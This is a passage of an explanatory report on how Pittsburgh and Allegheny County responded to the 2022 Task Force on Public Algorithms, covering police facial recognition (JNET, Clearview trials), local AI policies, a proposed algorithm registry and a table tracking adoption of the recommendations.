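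Mandatory rules can fail as well. Government Technology reported that Peduto, 15 months after becoming mayor, admitted the city was not following its ordinance on surveillance cameras, which he had pushed for himself. The city lacked the required guidelines against discrimination, and its review committee had no civilian members. Peduto said the city was not complying partly because the ordinance conflicted with the terms of federal grants that paid for many cameras.

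### Avoiding facial recognition

The task force told governments to avoid facial recognition and related systems, such as software that infers emotions from faces, "for the foreseeable future". Facial recognition is the only use it told them to avoid no matter how carefully they introduce it. The task force did not set criteria for when this advice should end.

One of the report's arguments is about errors, and it cites a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% to 34.7%. Police want to match a photograph to a name, which is a different task, so these figures do not measure how often a police search would pick the wrong person.

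Other evidence was closer to police work. In 2018 the ACLU ran photos of members of Congress through Amazon's face-matching software, which wrongly matched 28 of them with mugshots. Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a bad match. This evidence is too old to show how accurate face matching is in 2026. An agency that wants to argue from accuracy would need recent tests of the product it plans to use, on images as poor as those its officers would have.

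The task force said governments could use facial recognition for invasive surveillance even if its accuracy improves. Better accuracy arguably makes this worse, because a system that rarely makes mistakes is more useful for following people around a city. In October 2019, 21 local organizations asked the county's district attorney not to add facial recognition to his network of more than 1,000 cameras. The ACLU of Pennsylvania published their letter.

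Pittsburgh police had a written policy that the bureau "does not use facial recognition software or programs". But after the racial-justice protests of 2020, they used JNET, the state justice network, to identify a suspect in a rioting and burglary case from a photo that an analyst had obtained. JNET compares a photo with driver's license pictures and with photos from prisons, probation and parole. PublicSource reviewed 32 protest cases and found facial recognition in only that one. A city spokesperson said that officers treat a match as a lead and never as a positive identification. The spokesperson also said the bureau had not acquired the technology itself, which is a poor defense because the policy was about use.

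### The 2020 ordinance

The city council's September 2020 law on predictive policing also covers facial recognition. Police and other city bodies need the council's approval before they acquire or use either technology, PublicSource reported. In an emergency, the public safety director can authorize them for up to 90 days. The law does not apply to JNET. Councilman Ricky Burgess voted for it but called it "a Pinocchio bill" because police were already using facial recognition through the state and could continue to do so.

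An August draft, Pittsburgh City Council's *Ordinance amending and supplementing the Pittsburgh Code of Ordinances at Title One* (2020), had no JNET exception. It also covered information that another body had obtained with the technology, and it would have let people sue the city for damages. According to Biometric Update, the bill's sponsor, Corey O'Connor, was not sure the city had the power to block JNET. Computer science researchers told the council that the bill was too weak, and one urged a full ban (Davidson, 2020, *Pittsburgh City Council told facial recognition bill should be stronger*).

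The task force called the JNET exception "troubling" because the police had disciplined officers for misusing the network. The Pittsburgh Bureau of Police's *Annual Statistical Report 2019* lists nine actions for "JNET violations", six of them oral reprimands and three counseling. The task force counted four more cases in 2020. The 2019 figures do not show whether any officer misused facial recognition, since police can also look up photos in JNET without it. But some officers broke the network's rules, which is a good reason not to rely on those rules alone.

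The exception also extends beyond JNET, as TribLive reported that the law does not stop police from using programs that belong to other law enforcement bodies. A more recent New York case shows how this can work. City police were not allowed to search for faces outside their own photo repository, so a detective got help from a fire marshal with access to Clearview AI, a company that collects photos from the internet. Biometric Update reported that a judge dismissed the case.

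Pittsburgh officers had used Clearview too. In early 2021 a police spokesperson told PublicSource that the bureau did not use it. PublicSource later obtained email records showing that ten officers had signed up for free trials between December 2019 and December 2020, and that someone had logged in to two of those accounts after the ordinance passed. It reported that the logins broke the law. If they did, the ordinance covers more than purchases and would probably also apply to a revival of the hot-spot program.

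The police said that commanders had not known about the trials and that the searches led to no arrests. After reporters asked questions, the department told officers in a May 2021 memo that JNET was the only facial recognition they could use. The task force's report, published ten months later, did not mention Clearview, although the episode was strong local evidence that someone needs to check whether officers follow even a binding rule.

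## How the report was received and what was adopted

Since the Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms published its report in March 2022, the city and the county have both written rules on AI. Those rules mostly cover generative AI programs such as ChatGPT, which produce text or images. The task force was more concerned with systems that score or rank people and places, and there is much less evidence that either government has changed how it handles those.

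### Reception in 2022

Most of the early praise came from people who had worked on the report. The university's launch article, Pittwire's *A new Pitt Cyber report*, quoted only Hickton and Sherrill. It also described external reviews as being for systems "at higher risk of error", but the task force meant risk of harm, which is broader.

Hickton argued in an opinion piece for The Hill, *A much-needed model for monitoring government algorithms*, that governments across the country should treat the report as a model. Bills in Congress had not passed and mostly concerned private companies' algorithms. Local laws tended to deal with one use at a time, such as bans on facial recognition or New York City's required audits of hiring software. Hickton thought local governments had no successful template for algorithms in general.

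He was right about the gap in the law. His argument supports the need for a model, but it doesn't show that Pittsburgh's would work, and no government had tried it yet.

The government-technology press also covered the report favorably. GCN led with the advice to avoid facial recognition. Government Technology's *How Should Local Governments Approach AI and Algorithms?* focused on consulting residents before adopting a system, including on how officials should use the system's output. For example, if a pretrial score suggests that someone will miss a court date, officials can jail the person or send text reminders and arrange a ride. Neither article quoted a critic or an independent expert, so the coverage is better evidence of what interested reporters than of whether the advice was good.

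Government Technology also mistakenly presented regular reviews, "such as monthly", as part of the report's advice, without mentioning that the idea came from residents at the public meetings. This could mislead an official, because none of the seven recommendations calls for monthly review. A year later, Pitt Magazine counted only six recommendations, and its summary left out the one about evaluating whether the others work.

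### The city's response

In 2020, before the task force finished its work, Pittsburgh formed a data governance committee whose mission includes "accountable and bias-free utilization of computational algorithms", according to the City of Pittsburgh's *Establishment of Data Governance Committee*. The committee meets quarterly and consists of technology managers, data staff and coordinators from city departments. The city lists no residents or outside experts among its members.

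This committee heard a presentation on the task force's recommendations around the start of 2023. That spring, Belasco, by then the city's chief data officer, told Pitt Magazine that the city was considering the report as it developed a policy on algorithms. He had served on the government advisory panel and so knew the report well.

By July 2024 the city had an internal policy on algorithms. Heidi Norman, who ran its Department of Innovation and Performance, told PublicSource that the task force's recommendations had been helpful. She said the policy focused on questioning the companies that supply algorithms, so that staff understand what the software does and how it works.

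Norman gave the example of hiring software, which some departments, including hers, used to review job applicants and recommend some of them. The task force's definition would cover this software. Norman said the city had to understand "are we using those algorithms or not?", which suggests that it did not yet have a complete list.

Questioning vendors is close to what the task force recommended for procurement, and it is the best evidence that the report influenced the city. The evidence is not conclusive, because the city also drew on the Government AI Coalition, a network of more than 250 agencies that San Jose started and that shares template policies. The city declined to give PublicSource its policies, so residents could not check what staff ask vendors or whether a bad answer would stop a purchase.

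Schwanke commended both governments for developing guidance but urged them to be more open. She said published rules help residents and journalists see how officials approach AI and ask questions about it. She also worried about inconsistency, because the task force had found that some agencies were thinking hard about bias and accountability while others had more work to do. She criticized many municipalities for putting a "huge focus on gen-AI" when other types of AI were already affecting residents' lives.

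### The generative AI policy

Later in 2024, after PublicSource filed a request under Pennsylvania's Right-to-Know Law, the city released one of the policies it had refused to share, its rules on generative AI. Rich Lord, the outlet's managing editor, wrote that staff could not put private city data into tools like ChatGPT or ask them for facts or decisions. Staff also had to log any use of generative AI and disclose it to whoever received the finished work. Lord's article does not mention the separate policy on algorithms.

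The rules also prohibited using AI in any application that affects residents' rights or safety, which is stricter than the task force's advice on high-risk systems. But the ban was part of a policy on generative AI. It would bar a city employee from asking ChatGPT which landlords to investigate, for example, though it probably would not cover a vendor's statistical model that ranked landlords.

The city updated the policy in 2025 and made Microsoft's Copilot Chat the recommended tool, partly because the data employees enter stay within the city's own system. In 2026 the city's press secretary said the focus had been on familiarizing staff with the guidelines rather than publishing them, PublicSource reported. Tia Christopher, a consultant working with the city, described a three-year process with "stakeholder engagement", but the more than 200 people she had surveyed about the AI rollout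 were city employees. She planned to hold listening sessions and release the resulting case study internally.

In July 2026 PublicSource reported that the city was testing "Citybot", which would help residents file requests with its 311 service, and looking into generative AI for permit intake. Belasco and a colleague said that people would review AI's administrative work and that the city did not intend to replace plan reviewers. By the task force's standards Citybot is probably low risk, but the permit tool might need more consultation if it affected which applications moved forward.

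Norman left in January 2026. Her successor, Sylvia Harris, became permanent director in October and plans to focus on AI pilots and staff training while the city's budget tightens, according to *How Pittsburgh's new CIO plans to balance cybersecurity, AI pilots* (Crow, 2026). Harris presented to the task force when she was an assistant director in the same department. She and Belasco both know the project firsthand, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the reason if the city ignores the recommendations now.

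### Police tools

The city is least open about the police. In 2026, PublicSource asked Pittsburgh's public safety department which AI or algorithmic tools officers use and whether a formal policy covers them, but the department did not answer. Earlier reporting had established that officers use license plate readers and gunshot detectors. Cara Jones, cofounder of the local company Marinus Analytics, said that since 2015 the department had also used the company's product Traffic Jam, which scans online sex ads and images for evidence of trafficking. Jones said police usually cite the evidence it finds without naming the tool.

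Jones supports some transparency but thinks that if police share too much, traffickers will learn to avoid detection. That is a good reason to withhold details of how the software picks out an ad, but a weaker one for refusing to list the tools, particularly when the company has discussed one of them with a reporter.

### The county's response

Allegheny County was slower to write rules but has been more willing to publish them. In 2024 it blocked generative AI programs on its computers while an "AI Governance Working Group" from its technology and performance offices developed a policy. The group planned to address generative AI first and other kinds later, and the county had not decided whether to publish its policies, according to PublicSource.

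By September 2025 the county had issued guidelines requiring employees to disclose when they use AI to generate content, according to *Pennsylvania Tests AI in Government* (2025), a post on Conduit Street, a Maryland county association's blog. The county now offers a generative AI policy for download on its website, where Allegheny County's *Employment and HR-Related Policies* lists it alongside rules on vacation and county vehicles. The policy concerns employees' use of generative AI, so it would not tell a family how the county governs the AFST.

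The county was also writing an operations manual on AI, and County Manager John Fournier said in July 2026 that he expected to release it publicly within a few months. He told PublicSource that the county would not use AI without a very clear case that it would make things better for residents. This resembles the task force's advice to compare a system with the process it would replace, although Fournier did not explain who would judge the case or how. Schwanke is advising the county, so the manual may include more of the task force's ideas than the existing policy does.

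Neither government appears to have passed an ordinance based on the recommendations. County council members introduced an AI bill in September 2026, but it would require disclaimers on AI-created campaign content, as WPXI's *Allegheny County council members introducing legislation calling for disclaimer* (2026) reported.

The Housing Authority of the City of Pittsburgh was also preparing an AI pilot in 2025 to speed up housing recertifications and cut backlogs by as much as 75%, according to Conduit Street. Recertification checks whether a household still qualifies for housing assistance, so this pilot is much closer to the systems the task force worried about than an employee summarizing a memo. A mistake could cause someone to lose their home, though a long backlog also hurts tenants.

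Allegheny County has 129 municipalities besides Pittsburgh, and some have no AI rules. A Pitt Cyber team surveyed local officials across Pennsylvania in May and June 2026, and 81% of respondents said they had no generative AI policy, PublicSource reported. Most served places with 5,000 to 10,000 residents. Governments that small may find it hard to pay for the reviews and forums the task force recommended.

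### Designing a registry

Pitt Cyber did some of the work on an algorithm registry itself. It announced that it had received $85,000 from the Hillman Foundation for workshops to design a prototype website and for more public consultation. The designers were task force member Farzan, Robert Gradeck of the Western Pennsylvania Regional Data Center, and Carl DiSalvo of Georgia Tech.

DiSalvo, Farzan and Gradeck (2023), in *Considerations for Public Algorithmic Registries*, looked at what New York City, Helsinki, Amsterdam and Seattle already published and at what researchers recommended. Their suggestions for an entry go well beyond the six items in the task force's public notice:

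- **Purpose:** what the system is for, what triggers its use, and how staff made the decision without it
- **Agency:** a contact person, who uses the system, how they are trained, and the contract
- **Developer:** qualifications, payments received, and any lawsuits
- **Model:** the techniques, the uses it was and was not built for, and what role people play in the decision
- **Data:** where the data come from, what is missing, and known errors or biases
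- **Reviews:** who has audited the system, when, and any plans to repeat the audit

An entry for the city's hiring software, for instance, would name the vendor and its fee, and explain whether a recruiter looks at every application or only the recommended ones. A rejected applicant could then decide whether to ask for a second look. The researchers also suggested that the website explain how to challenge a decision or correct a mistake.

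They proposed also listing the algorithms that an agency has excluded from the registry, so that readers could dispute an exclusion. This would not help with systems that nobody reported, such as the police officers' Clearview trials.

Filling in every field for every system would be a lot of work. New York's staff recommended two tiers, with limited information about each tool and more about higher-risk ones. They advised other cities not to be too ambitious at first. New York trained each department separately over four months and appointed coordinators who reported to a central office, much as in its open data program.

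Pittsburgh could probably copy this fairly easily, since its departments already have data coordinators trained to make inventories. New York's reporting process also weakens Hickton's claim that local governments had no template to follow. It was already running when he wrote and covered algorithmic tools in general, though it was not a complete framework.

DiSalvo and colleagues thought that publishing information would not make agencies accountable unless residents used it in public debate and politics and agencies shared power over the decisions. They cited a 2021 report in which Data & Society, a research institute, argued that an accountability framework needs legitimacy from legislation or strong norms. Pittsburgh's recommendations have no legislation behind them, and the city lacks a strong norm of disclosure, since it has kept its AI policy internal for years.

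The prototype is a set of interface sketches, which Pitt Cyber's *AI & Algorithmic Registries* offers as an example for governments. There is no sign that the city or county has built a working registry from it. In July 2026, Schwanke still described a registry as something local officials could decide to create.

Pitt Cyber has also continued to study how cities buy AI. It says it presented a paper on the subject at a 2025 academic conference and wrote guidance for procurement staff. This may help agencies that want to check their AI purchases, but it doesn't show that Pittsburgh or the county checks its own.

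### Evidence of adoption

In the table, "no evidence found" means no public sign of adoption had been found as of December 2026. An agency could be checking its purchases privately, but a public registry or a consultation with residents would be visible, so the lack of evidence is a stronger sign that those were not adopted.

| Recommendation | City of Pittsburgh | Allegheny County |
| --- | --- | --- |
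| Public participation in proportion to risk | No evidence found; the known AI consultation was with employees | No evidence found since the report |
| Public involvement from the earliest stages | No evidence found | No evidence found since the report |
| Third-party reviews of higher-risk systems | No evidence found | No evidence found of new reviews; those of the AFST came before the report |
| Check for algorithms in procurement | Partial: an unpublished policy on questioning vendors | No evidence found |
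| Public registry | No evidence found | No evidence found |
| Avoid facial recognition | Partial: a 2020 ordinance restricts it but exempts JNET | No evidence found |
| Evaluate the recommendations | No evidence found | No evidence found |
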